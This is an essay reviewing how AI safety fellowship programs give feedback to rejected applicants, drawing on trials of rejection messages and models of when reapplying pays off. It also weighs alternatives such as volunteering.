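Programs can also send every applicant the same description of what separated good applications from weak ones, so that applicants can compare their own answers with it. For an exercise about a risk scenario, the same commenter would tell everyone that strong candidates identified the main issues, explained their consequences and put the steps in a workable order, while weaker ones found at most two issues or didn't explain why they mattered.

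*Giving scalable feedback to job applicants (BC #16)* (gergo, 2026) quotes an email that lists reasons why applicants were rejected for the job of director of ENAIS, a European AI safety network. The strongest candidates had already built up AI safety groups or programs, understood catastrophic risks, and lived in Europe or would move there. They had also tended to go to several effective altruism conferences, which gergo admits is not an ideal criterion. Some of the people gergo turned down had more impressive careers than gergo's own, but no experience of this kind of work. Others were mainly interested in AI ethics, which was outside the job. Several candidates thanked gergo for the email. Applicants can't be sure from a list like this which reason applied to them, but someone with 20 years in management and no AI safety experience could make a good guess.

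Helse Vest, a Norwegian health authority that funds research, has a rule that limits arguments like those that wore down the Recurse Center's staff. Under its *Guidelines for feedback and complaints procedures*, it gives unsuccessful applicants general feedback within three weeks of announcing its awards. They can appeal if the authority broke its own procedure, but not because they disagree with its academic judgement. A fellowship could adopt the same rule in one sentence, which would also give applicants a way to report errors like SPAR's.

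### Passing near-misses to other programs

An applicant who narrowly misses a place at one program may be a good fit for another, and programs already cooperate a little. In 2023 ERA forwarded some candidates to MATS, XLab and a Swiss program called CHERI. Astra applicants can reuse their references and coding scores from MATS. Something similar happens within MATS, where 18 of the 108 people who accepted a place in Summer 2026 joined a stream they hadn't listed as a preference, often because they hadn't submitted any preferences.

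The applicant who disliked hollow praise proposes that programs write a letter of recommendation for promising people they reject. The letter would name the person's strengths and weaknesses, explain why they didn't get a place, and recommend that other programs fast-track them. If staff wouldn't be comfortable signing such a letter, they shouldn't tell the applicant that they were impressed. The next program can check specific claims against its own tests, so a program that oversells people would soon lose its credibility. Programs can easily protect privacy by giving the letter to the applicant, who chooses where to send it. The work is also manageable, since letters for the 63 people on the MATS waiting list would take about 32 hours at half an hour each. The letters would also give applicants individual feedback.

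The proposer thinks only the largest programs, such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's, could make these letters normal. The letters would also have to arrive before other programs' deadlines. MATS planned to send its Winter 2027 offers in early to mid-November, but ERA's winter round had closed on 3 November the year before.

CalEA goes further and proposes that programs send near-misses directly to one another. It argues that a program that trusts another's graduates should also trust the other's judgement of who nearly got in. But employers trust graduates largely because a mentor has worked with them for months, which isn't true of near-misses. CalEA also acknowledges that reviewers are already busy, and that it's often hard to tell which other program would suit applicants because they tailor their applications.

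Consent is a smaller obstacle. ML4Good's re-application form covers the use of people's data by its own teams and by companies that help with recruitment, but not by other programs, so ML4Good would presumably have to ask before passing on anyone's details. Some organisations already include a box that applicants can tick to allow this, and one forum user who always ticks it has received invitations to apply for jobs as a result.

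A lack of places is harder to overcome. If MATS sends its near-misses to Astra, they compete with many other applicants there, and anyone who gets in takes a place from someone else. Forwarding applicants helps most when the other program has spare places or wants different people, such as the generalists whom research fellowships tend to miss. CalEA also suggests an event where near-misses could meet several organisations at once, but isn't sure the organisations would come.

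The most ambitious proposal is a shared database that classifies rejected applicants by type. CalEA reports that someone is already building one, but it isn't public yet and its compliance with data-protection law is uncertain. European law gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them and to have errors corrected. If that applied here, applicants could see how they had been classified, and programs would face the same difficulties as if they had given individual feedback.

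A shared record could also spread one program's mistakes to all the others. In the earlier example, strong applicants had a 9% chance at each of seven independent programs, which gave them a 48% chance of at least one offer. If all seven relied on the same verdict, that would fall to 9%. Real programs wouldn't copy each other completely, but a reviewer with 3,000 applications might well skip someone MATS had labelled a long shot. Sharing only recommendations would reduce this risk, especially if reviewers saw them after scoring the application.

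## Trials of feedback and support after rejection

A program can't find out whether a better rejection letter works just by comparing people who got one with people who didn't. SPAR sends an encouraging email to applicants in its top 10%. Suppose half of them apply again, compared with a quarter of other rejected applicants. The email may have encouraged them, or stronger applicants may have been more likely to reapply anyway. Similarly, the 23 people who asked ERA for feedback in 2023 were probably keener than the 500 or so who didn't. Comparing programs has the same problem, because a program that writes careful letters may also have more places or more experienced applicants.

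A randomised trial avoids these problems. The program picks at random which rejected applicants get the new letter, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. None of the 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* has published a trial of any kind. The closest evidence comes from research funders, whose trials are still running, and from employers.

### Telling grant applicants where they ranked

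Sofie Cairo of Copenhagen Business School is running a trial with the Lundbeck Foundation, a Danish research funder. Cairo's plan, *Staying in the game* (2025) in the AEA RCT Registry, covers about 930 rejected applicants to three grant programs, most of them early in their careers. All of them receive general statistics about the competition. Beyond that, 440 people learn how they ranked and get personal feedback on their application, 175 get the feedback without the rank, and 275 get neither. (These numbers add up to 890, and the plan doesn't account for the other 40.)

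Before assigning anyone to a group, Cairo sorts the applicants into those whose proposals were good enough to fund, the better half of the rest, and the weaker half. Cairo then splits each category by gender and randomises within each subgroup, so chance can't put most of the near-misses into one group.

The main outcome is whether people apply to the foundation again within one to two years. Cairo will also follow their publications, citations and promotions. Applicants estimate their rank and chances when they apply, after the rejection, and after the message. Nobody had asked the Dutch near-misses for such estimates, so this trial could show whether people who narrowly miss a grant underrate themselves.

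Cairo predicts that learning their rank will encourage the strongest applicants and deter the weakest. Someone who just missed the cutoff may have assumed they were near the bottom, and now has a reason to apply again. Someone near the bottom may decide to spend the time on something else. A funder would welcome both changes, but they make the average result hard to interpret. If the 220 people who get good news apply 10 percentage points more often, and the 220 who get bad news apply 10 points less often, the average effect is zero even though both groups responded as Cairo hoped.

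The smallest change in reapplication that the trial can detect with its full sample is 7 to 8%, presumably meaning percentage points. That is more than a third of the 19-point participation gap in the Dutch grant competitions, so the trial could miss a smaller but still useful effect. With only half the sample, such as the people who would get good news, the smallest detectable effect is about 1.4 times as large, or 10 to 11 points. Cairo acknowledges that the trial may be too small to compare people by gender, quality or seniority, though the foundation is willing to extend it. The trial also can't separate the effects of rank and feedback for senior applicants, because everyone in the group that gets feedback without a rank is junior.

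The trial runs until the end of 2028, and no early results seem to be public. Cairo's page mentions experiments with two Danish funders but gives no findings. The other experiment may be the trial that Butera (2025) registered as *Reapplication for science funding*. About 1,000 unsuccessful applicants take part, and half receive information tailored to their proposal. Butera will check after one and two years whether they have reapplied and whether they have won funding. That trial should finish in 2027, so its results may come out first.

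### Who applies again after losing a job

Two completed experiments with employers suggest that encouragement doesn't always work as intended. In *Closing the Gender Gap in Re-Applications for Senior Roles*, Bohnet, Chai and colleagues studied 1,386 people who had been rejected in the final round for a senior job with a large public employer in Australia. A third heard nothing more. Another third received an email a few days later saying that fewer than one in five applicants got as far as they had, that most people apply several times before they succeed, and that the employer would like them to apply again. The rest received the email and then a phone call from a member of staff, who pointed out suitable vacancies. Women who got the call also heard that the employer wanted more women in senior roles.

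The table shows the share of each group that applied for another senior role within six months.

| Message after the rejection | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 59.5% |
| Email | 45.4% | 50.9% |
| Email and phone call | 51.9% | 54.1% |

The call and email together raised women's reapplication rate by 10.9 percentage points. The email alone had no significant effect on women's rate, but it lowered men's by 8.6 points. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that men may have taken it for a generic message that everyone received, and concluded that they would face more competition next time. They hadn't predicted any effect on men, and the result is only just significant (p = 0.041), so it may be due to chance. But the email resembles the letters that many AI safety programs send, so those programs can't assume their letters are harmless.

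For women and men together, the email alone reduced reapplications by about 3 points, and the email plus the call increased them by about 1 point. Chance could easily explain either figure. An employer that only wanted more reapplications overall would have gained almost nothing from the calls. The trial also can't show which part of the call persuaded women, since the call combined personal attention, a list of vacancies and the statement about wanting more women.

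The reason given for a rejection may also affect whether people apply again. In *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence*, Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021) randomly assigned one of three text messages to 7,837 people whom a temporary staffing company in India had rejected. One message said that the successful candidates were "closer matches for the position", another that they were "better qualified", and the third gave no reason. Among women, 10.8% of those who got the message about fit applied for another job within two months, compared with 6.7% for the message about qualifications and 7.3% for the message with no reason. Among men, 12% to 13% applied whichever message they got.

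When Bapna and colleagues showed the messages to 100 people in an online survey, respondents tended to find the one about qualifications demeaning and the one without a reason vague. The staffing company sent the message about fit at random, whatever the real reason for the rejection. A program could easily copy its wording, but it wouldn't always be true. It suits a lawyer who applied to a machine-learning stream, but a long-shot applicant may look for a better-matched stream that doesn't exist.

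Women were also less likely than men to apply again in other studies of hiring. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo (2017), in *Leaning Out*, used records from an executive search firm, a survey and an experiment with executives. According to London Business School's *How to stop women leaning out*, the research covered 10,000 senior executives in the UK. Rejection made both sexes less willing to consider another job with the same firm, but the effect was more than one and a half times as strong for women. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo attribute the difference to how fair people thought the process was. Women are a minority in senior roles and have more reason to wonder whether they belong, so they notice signs of unfair treatment sooner and give them more weight. If this is right, a rejected woman may care more about an explanation of how the program decided than about praise.

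A study of freelancers is closer to the technical side of AI safety. It covered 700,000 applications on an online marketplace from 2000 to 2012. Knowledge at Wharton reports that women rejected for programming and other IT jobs were less likely than rejected men to apply again. Nobody has published the same comparison for AI safety applicants, who may differ from executives and freelancers, especially as many are students applying to their first program.

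Getting more people to reapply can also do harm. London Business School's *Gender differences in reapplication* presents a mathematical model using data from executive hiring, crowdfunding and patents. In the model, persuading more women to reapply can leave fewer women in the long run, because more of them are rejected and rejection drives women out faster than men. Lowering the rejection rate for everyone worked better. AI safety programs have a fixed number of places, so a letter that brings back 100 more people may mostly add rejections, yet it would look successful in a trial that counted only reapplications.

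### Coaching, bridge grants and certificates

A letter may persuade someone to apply again without improving their next application, but coaching might improve it. *Grant writing coaching groups* (Okuyemi, Weber-Main and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 367 American medical researchers who were writing grant proposals. Everyone had eight group sessions over five months, in which an experienced researcher and the other members commented on their drafts. Members of some groups could also have up to ten hours of individual coaching over the next 18 months. In some groups, each participant's scientific mentor had a formal role, which included reviewing an early draft, attending a session and meeting the coach.

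Within two years, 69% of participants had submitted at least one proposal to a national funder. The share ranged from 66% to 75% across the four versions of the program, which did not differ significantly. University faculty were more likely to win a grant within 30 months if their mentors had a formal role (42%, compared with 28% of other faculty). Postdoctoral researchers, who are more like fellowship applicants, won at almost the same rate either way (23% and 21%), but there were only 96 of them.

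Everyone in the trial received coaching, so it can't show whether coaching raised the 69%. That figure would probably have been high anyway, because the researchers accepted only people who were already writing a proposal and had the data and time to finish it. They also didn't select people who had been rejected for a grant. Before the trial, 72% of participants had applied for a research grant and 59% had won one, so most of them were not deciding whether to try again after a rejection.

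One result does hint at a benefit for people who have applied before. Among faculty who had previously submitted a research proposal, those with access to the longer coaching had about twice the odds of success when they applied. Okuyemi and colleagues think this may be because coaches helped them interpret reviewers' comments and prepare a resubmission. But the researchers compared many subgroups, so this difference could be due to chance.

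The trial also turned away 158 eligible people because its groups were full. Assigning places by lottery would have made those people a comparison group without coaching, and the researchers would only have had to look up their later grants. Instead, the researchers gave preference to men and to ethnic groups that are underrepresented in medical research. AI safety programs that offer coaching or workshops to near-misses could use a lottery to create such a comparison group when more people want places than the programs can accept.

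Some funders give money to near-misses. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants it couldn't fund, to help them strengthen their proposals and reapply. In RoRI's announcement of the six-funder replication, Vincent Traag recommends this kind of support for "talented but unlucky scientists". Early winners had less of a lead over early losers at CIHR than at most of the other funders, and the bridge grants may be one reason. But the funders differ in many ways, and no one seems to have compared near-misses who got a bridge grant with similar applicants who didn't.

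There is better evidence that gaps in funding do damage. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied American laboratories that depended on a single NIH research grant. When the money stopped for more than 30 days, the probability that a staff member was no longer working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, a relative increase of 40%. These people already had jobs paid for by the grant, so the result has little bearing on a student who misses a fellowship. It is more relevant to career changers who have resigned and are living on savings while they wait for the next round.

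Luxembourg's national research fund, FNR, takes a much cheaper approach, giving merit certificates to applicants whose proposals it judged good enough to fund but couldn't afford. It hopes the certificates will encourage people to stay engaged and apply again, but has published no figures on whether they do. It could find out by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a certificate, since neither group got money. Collecting enough cases would take years, because the fund's two programs in the six-funder replication had only 1,263 applications between 2009 and 2022.

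### A trial that an AI safety program could run

An AI safety program could start by testing its rejection letters. Many organisations send everyone the same letter, as *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out, so that letter can serve as the comparison. A random half of the near-misses would get it, and the other half would get a letter saying how far they got, the main reason they missed a place and one thing to do next. If the new letter worked, the program wouldn't know which part had helped. Bohnet and colleagues accepted the same drawback to test the strongest message they could, which makes sense when there are few applicants.

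MATS would have enough people to make such a trial worthwhile. In Summer 2026, 63 applicants ended up on its waiting list and about 615 more reached the mentors but weren't ranked by any stream, for a total of about 678. Staff should write down the reason for each rejection before the draw, so that knowing who will get the new letter can't influence what they write. At five minutes per person, this would take about 57 hours. MATS could then randomise separately within each group, and by gender, as Cairo does.

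The trial should leave out people who were rejected at earlier stages, or test them separately. An honest letter might well make a long-shot applicant less likely to apply again, which could cancel out the effect on near-misses if both groups were in the same trial.

MATS could see from its own records who applied again within a year. A more important outcome is whether people are working on AI safety two years later, at any organisation or on their own project. The program would have to look for everyone in the draw, including those who never applied again, because comparing only reapplicants would reintroduce collider bias. Reviewers in the next round shouldn't know who got which letter. Anyone rejected again should get the same kind of letter as before, a rule Bapna and colleagues also followed.

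The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the program wants to be able to detect:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who get each letter, $p_1$ is the share who apply again after the old letter, and $p_2$ is the share who do so after the new one. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Nobody knows how many rejected AI safety applicants try again, but 40% of the Dutch near-misses did. If the new letter raised that to 50%:

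$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{0.1^2} \approx 385$$

The trial would need about 770 people in total. The table gives the totals for some other effect sizes, using made-up rates of working in the field.

| Outcome | Old letter | New letter | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies again within a year | 40% | 50% | 770 |
| Applies again within a year | 40% | 45% | 3,060 |
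| Works on AI safety two years later | 20% | 30% | 580 |
| Works on AI safety two years later | 20% | 25% | 2,180 |

One round of MATS is slightly too small to detect a 10-point rise in reapplications, but two rounds would be enough. A letter is unlikely to lead 10% of its readers into a new career, so the effect in the last row is more realistic for a trial that measures work in the field. Detecting it would take more than three rounds, or several programs using the same two letters and pooling their results.

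The 63 people on the waiting list are far too few for a trial of their own. With about 32 people receiving each letter, MATS could reliably detect only a jump from 40% to about 73%. SPAR may be better placed to study the closest near-misses, since the top 10% of its applicants could include several hundred people in a single round. SPAR already emails them separately, so it would only have to write a second version and send it to a random half.

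## When applying again pays

Nearly every program tells the people it rejects to apply again. Selection is partly luck, good applicants outnumber places, and people improve. SPAR points out that the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small, and that the next round will have different mentors who make their own decisions. MATS routinely accepts people who have applied many times, according to its application page.

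These are good reasons for some people to try again. But every rejected applicant hears them, so they don't help anyone judge how likely their own next attempt is to succeed, or whether to spend the time on something else.

### Why ten chances of 5% rarely make 40%

Someone with a 5% chance each time, a little below the MATS acceptance rate, seems to have a good chance of at least one offer in ten attempts:

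$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

This is correct only if the attempts are independent, so that one result doesn't help predict the next. In practice, programs look for similar things, so an application that one program considers weak will probably seem weak to the others.

MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* shows that an applicant's attempts can be far from independent. Among Summer 2026 applicants who applied to one or two streams, 5.5% made at least one stream's ranked list, or about 4% per stream. Applicants to more than 20 streams sent 26.5 applications on average. If each application had an independent 4% chance, about 66% of these applicants would have made a list, but only 23% did. They also had much higher central scores than applicants to one or two streams, so if the attempts were independent, they should have done even better than 66%. Some may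 have rushed their answers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

Offers also tend to go to the same people. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a round with 40 mentors in which its author got interviews with 12 and offers from 5.

### How much five rejections reveal

In the earlier example, an applicant learned fairly little from seven plain rejections. A similar model, also with made-up numbers, shows how much more applicants could learn if programs reported near-misses. In this model, half of applicants are strong and have a 20% chance of getting into any one program, while the other half are weak and have a 2% chance. Applicants don't know which group they are in, so before applying anywhere, each should estimate their chance at 11%.

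Strong applicants are less likely to be rejected five times in a row:

$$\text{strong: } 0.8^5 \approx 0.33 \qquad \text{weak: } 0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

Among people with five rejections, the strong now make up 27% (0.33 out of 1.23), down from half. Their average chance at the sixth program is:

$$0.27 \times 20\% + 0.73 \times 2\% \approx 7\%$$

Now suppose that programs tell people when they came close. Near-misses make up 40% of strong applicants' rejections and 5% of weak applicants' rejections. For someone with two near-misses and three ordinary rejections, the sums are:

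$$\text{strong: } 0.328 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6^3 \approx 0.0113$$

$$\text{weak: } 0.904 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.0019$$

(The two near-misses could come in any of ten orders, but that multiplies both figures by ten, so the comparison doesn't change.) There is about an 85% probability that this person is strong, so their chance of success next time is about 17%. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

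| Near-misses among five rejections | Share of people with five rejections | Probability of being strong | Chance at the next program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reported | 100% | 27% | 7% |
| None | 59% | 4% | 2.6% |
| One | 22% | 32% | 8% |
| Two | 11% | 85% | 17% |
| Three or more | 8% | 99% | 20% |

If every program sends the same plain letter, all these people will put their chance at 7%. Most are too optimistic and should change something before they apply again. About a fifth are too pessimistic, and some of those will give up despite a good chance of getting in. A separate near-miss letter, which *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends, would help both groups, as long as programs didn't send it to everyone.

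The gap between strong and weak applicants in the model is realistic for MATS. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, 29% of the top fifth by central score made a stream's ranked list, compared with about 2% of the bottom three fifths. The model's near-miss rates are harder to defend, because about a fifth of its first rejections are near-misses, while only 3% of the people MATS turned down were on its waiting list. If near-misses are that rare, applicants would learn very little from not having one.

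Even without a more informative rejection letter, applicants can get some of this information from how far they got. Someone who keeps reaching the last stage has better prospects than someone who keeps failing at the first, even if both have been rejected five times.

### Getting better between attempts

In the model so far, nobody improves. Suppose instead that a tenth of the remaining weak applicants become strong between one application and the next, perhaps by finishing a research project. After the first round, 40 of every 50 strong applicants and 49 of every 50 weak ones are still looking for a place. About five of the 49 then improve, which leaves roughly 45 strong and 44 weak. The same share improves after each round, so someone with five plain rejections still has about an 11% chance of being accepted on the next application.

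Improving at that rate is just enough to offset the lower chances that the rejections suggest. But a person who sends five applications in the same month has no time to improve between them.

The best evidence on whether MATS applicants improve comes from those who had applied before, whom streams ranked more than twice as often as first-timers. MATS attributes most of this gap to the early stages, but judging by its figures, the mentors' stage mattered at least as much. On the empirical track, 49% of returning applicants reached the mentors, compared with 31% of first-timers. Of those who got that far, streams ranked 26% of the returning applicants and 15% of the first-timers, although the two groups had almost the same central scores. Returning applicants may have learned to write better stream applications, but they may also have been the people who came closest the first time.

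There is far more data on repeated failure outside AI safety. *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers 776,721 applications for the NIH's R01 grant, 58,111 startups and 170,350 terrorist attacks. In the study, a startup counted as a success if it went public or sold for a high price, and an attack did if it killed someone.

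In all three datasets, people's last failure before succeeding was better than their first, though for startups the difference could be due to chance. Luck alone would produce no such improvement. Long runs of failure were also more common than luck predicts, whereas they would be rarer if everyone learned steadily.

Yin and colleagues built a model that fits both facts. An attempt consists of many parts, such as a proposal's budget and preliminary data, and each part has a quality score between 0 and 1. When people try again, they either rewrite a part or reuse the best version from their last $k$ attempts. Rewriting takes time and produces a random new score. The probability of rewriting a part is:

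$$p = (1 - x^*)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x^*$ is the score of the best version among those $k$ attempts, and a higher $\alpha$ makes people more willing to leave a part alone. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a value from the paper's simulations, people rewrite a part that scores 0.3 about 81% of the time and a part that scores 0.9 about 25% of the time.

The outcome depends on $k$, the number of earlier attempts a person draws on. When $k$ is below $1/\alpha$, people lose their good versions before they can build on them, so they may improve a little at first but then stagnate. Above that threshold, good versions last long enough for quality to keep rising, and each new attempt takes less time because fewer parts need rewriting. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the threshold is about 1.7, so someone who uses only their last attempt stagnates, while someone who uses their last two makes progress. Using the last three works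 as well as using every attempt.

Small differences in how people use their earlier attempts could therefore lead to very different results, and the data fit this. People who eventually succeeded had failed about as many times as those who never succeeded. Among people with several failures, the two groups also started with similar scores, but they had begun to diverge by the second attempt. Those who later succeeded had improved and came back faster after each failure, while the others did neither. Given one eventual NIH grant winner and one person who never won, the researchers could pick the winner about 70% of the time using only the timing of each person's first three failures, compared with 50% by guessing.

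The people who stagnate in the model work at least as much as the others. An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, points out that they make more changes, many of them to parts that were already good.

This would be useful to know after a rejection, but there are reasons for caution. The unsuccessful group consists of people who failed and then made no further attempt for at least five years. Losing interest or having less time could also explain why they came back more slowly and improved less. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that these people were simply putting their effort elsewhere, because the pattern appears in such different fields, but that doesn't rule it out. The difference in second-attempt scores at NIH was only just significant (p = 0.04). Yin and colleagues could check whether people reused parts of earlier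 proposals only by comparing subject keywords, and only for people who later succeeded, and nobody has tested whether the unsuccessful group really threw away good work.

NIH applicants also get scores and comments from reviewers, so they have some idea of what to keep. After a rejection without feedback, an AI safety applicant may not know whether the research proposal was the best or worst part of the application. The stage they reached is again the best clue. Someone who passed the tests but didn't interest any mentor should probably keep the CV and rewrite the answers to the streams' questions.

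### What each attempt costs

The applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS also recorded the time spent applying to six other programs. Most of the applications were for winter 2026, but the SPAR round was in autumn 2025 and the internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was for the following summer.

| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| Astra | 15.5 | Offer, accepted |
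| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| LASR Labs (London) | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| CHAI | 3 | No decision yet |

The Astra figure excludes a two-hour coding test that also counted for MATS. In total, the applicant spent 61 hours and got three offers, about 20 hours per offer, which few people will match.

Applicants who are rejected early lose much less time. At most of these programs, the first form took one to four hours, and the long tests came later. The Autumn 2026 MATS fellow spent 35 to 40 hours on the MATS application alone, but only two of those hours on the first form.

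The seven applications took about nine hours each. At that rate, someone with a 17% chance each time spends about 52 hours per expected offer, someone with a 7% chance about 130, and someone with a 2.6% chance about 340. The last figure is probably too high, because weak applicants tend to fail before the long tests. Even so, people with identical rejection letters could need very different amounts of time to get an offer, and 340 hours would be enough for a decent research project.

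One fellowship with an acceptance rate of about 3.5% published a calculator for people who were unsure about applying. In one example, a student has a 2% chance of getting in and would spend four hours applying, which they value at £20 an hour. The fellowship would be worth £12,500 more to them than their alternative, so applying costs £80 of their time and returns £250 on average. But £8,000 of that £12,500 is a guess at the value of the research, the contacts and the effect on the student's career, and a high enough guess would make almost any application look worthwhile.

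A discouraged applicant replied that many people already send as many applications as they can manage. For them, the alternative to a long shot is an application with better odds, which is also more likely to lead to an interview and teach them something. The applicant added that a long series of rejections is demoralising. The calculator's author suggested including this in the value people put on their time. That is reasonable, but it is hard to predict how much the next rejection will hurt.

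### Whether persistence helps the field

Applying again can be worthwhile for the applicant without helping AI safety. If the number of places is fixed, someone who gets into MATS on a third attempt takes a place that another person would have had. Persistence then helps the field only if programs end up choosing better people, applicants learn something by applying, or it keeps people in the field who would otherwise have left.

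More applicants should let mentors choose better fellows, but the improvement may be small. MATS reports that over four cohorts, completed applications ranged from 878 to 1,454, while mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Mentors may rate fellows against what they have come to expect, which would hide some improvement. But MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* calls fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork". When a reapplicant takes a place from someone almost equally good, the field gains very little.

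Learning is a better reason to apply again, because people keep what they have learned even if they never get in. How much they learn depends on what they do between attempts. Replicating a published paper teaches them something about research, but rewriting the same personal statement a fourth time probably doesn't.

Keeping people in the field is harder to count as a gain because, however many people reapply, someone always narrowly misses a place and may leave instead. The field gains only if the reapplicant would have left and the person they displace stays. Some displaced people probably would stay. In Summer 2023, MATS asked its scholars what they might have done without the program, allowing more than one answer. Half chose independent research, 46% chose studying on their own, and 41% chose a job at a technology company. These are guesses by people who got in, from one summer, so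 they are weak evidence of how long someone would keep going without support.

Applying also takes time. Nearly 680 people reached the MATS mentors in Summer 2026 without getting an offer. If each had spent 22 hours applying, that would be about 15,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Some of that time is useful practice, since many streams ask for research proposals, but much of it isn't.

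There are two good replies to this argument. First, the number of places isn't fixed. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year to expand, so someone who stays ready for another year may fill a place that doesn't exist yet. The number of applicants has grown too, so more places don't guarantee better odds. Second, people who apply everywhere take up fewer places than it seems. The applicant with three offers accepted Astra's, so ERA could give the place it had offered to someone else.

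The other reply is that people can contribute without a program. The essay *Stop Applying And Get To Work* argues that those who expect powerful AI soon, and have already had several rejections, should do useful work instead of trying to look competent. Its author spent about seven months of 2025 mostly on applications before offering help directly to existing projects. Volunteering like this doesn't take a place from anyone, although volunteers still need some of the organisers' time.

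### Choosing something else

A program offers skills, career capital (a record that employers recognise) and contacts in the field, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. The best alternative depends on which of these an applicant lacks.

The author who compared rejection letters from 26 organisations also proposed a "readiness grid" to help people choose. It has columns for technical research, policy and governance, and generalist work. The rows run from activities open to anyone up to the most competitive programs:

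- Stage 0 needs no application and includes hackathons, reading groups and self-study.
- Stage 1 teaches the foundations, through BlueDot's courses and ML4Good's camps, for example.
- Stage 2 offers a first project with a mentor. SPAR, MARS, Pivotal and ERA are here.
- Stage 3 includes MATS, Astra, the Anthropic fellowship and, for policy, Horizon.

An applicant who needs more training can apply to a program one row down, and one who chose the wrong subject can apply to a program in another column. An applicant who was narrowly rejected can try another option in the same box. The table is more useful than a single ranking of programs by difficulty, which would send a lawyer who failed a technical test to an easier technical course.

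The placements are less convincing than the idea. The author filled in the grid with help from Claude and describes the results as partly based on "vibes". One commenter called it "wild" to put SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which are part-time and unpaid, in the same box as ERA, a competitive, paid, full-time fellowship. The commenter would put ERA a level above them and the elite fellowships higher still.

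Lower rows aren't always easier to get into. ERA and Pivotal are a row below MATS but accept a smaller share of their applicants. Someone who moves down from MATS to ERA may face worse odds, though the two programs attract different applicants, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

SPAR is a more realistic step down. In autumn 2025, it accepted 20% of people who applied to three to five projects, and participants can keep a job or continue a degree. They also get a mentor who can write a reference, and MATS found that references from AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind. But few people seem to use one fellowship to get into another. In the largest set of alumni profiles, only 12% of alumni had done another fellowship first, though some may not have listed short or part-time programs.

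Near-misses may do better applying to another stream than to an easier program. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares how 25 streams ranked their applicants with how the central scores ranked them. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Most streams ranked only five to ten people, so chance explains some of this spread, but streams clearly don't all prefer the same applicants.

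The evidence on how many streams to try is less clear. MATS concludes that adding more makes little difference after accounting for an applicant's quality, but in its own statistical model the number of streams had a larger effect than the central score (0.28 compared with 0.19). The figures for different numbers of applications suggest that going from one or two streams to about four is worthwhile, but doubling that number may not be. Of the people who applied to three to five streams, 19% made a ranked list, about the same as the 18% of those who applied to six to ten.

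Publishing independent work suits people who have the skills but no track record. Of the signals MATS examined, publication record predicted fellows' performance most consistently across several cohorts, although no part of the application predicted it strongly. A finished replication or a careful blog post also remains useful if the next program rejects the applicant.

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends starting with other people's projects by choosing a risk, finding out who is already working on it, and offering them specific help, such as fixing mistakes on their website. This occasionally leads to a real position. One volunteer helped to run an organisation that maintains online guides to AI safety, and a contributor to the essay later handed the organisation over to them.

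Several commenters on the essay thought this advice would suit only some people. Choosing what to work on is difficult without a mentor, and policy work can do harm if the person doesn't know what they are doing. When someone proposed linking to the essay in rejection letters, another commenter worried that applicants would read the letter as refusing to fund them and then asking them to do the work for free.

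Money is the biggest obstacle. The essay is meant for people with savings, and one commenter recommended having enough to last at least six months longer than they expect to need. People with children or debts may do better to take an ordinary job and come back later. Commenters thought many could still find four to eight hours a week for a project, and an engineering job teaches skills that many streams want. The main risk is that the field will change while they are away. They can keep the option open by filling in a first form once a year, which takes only a few hours. If their applications start getting past the first stages, it may be worth putting in more time.
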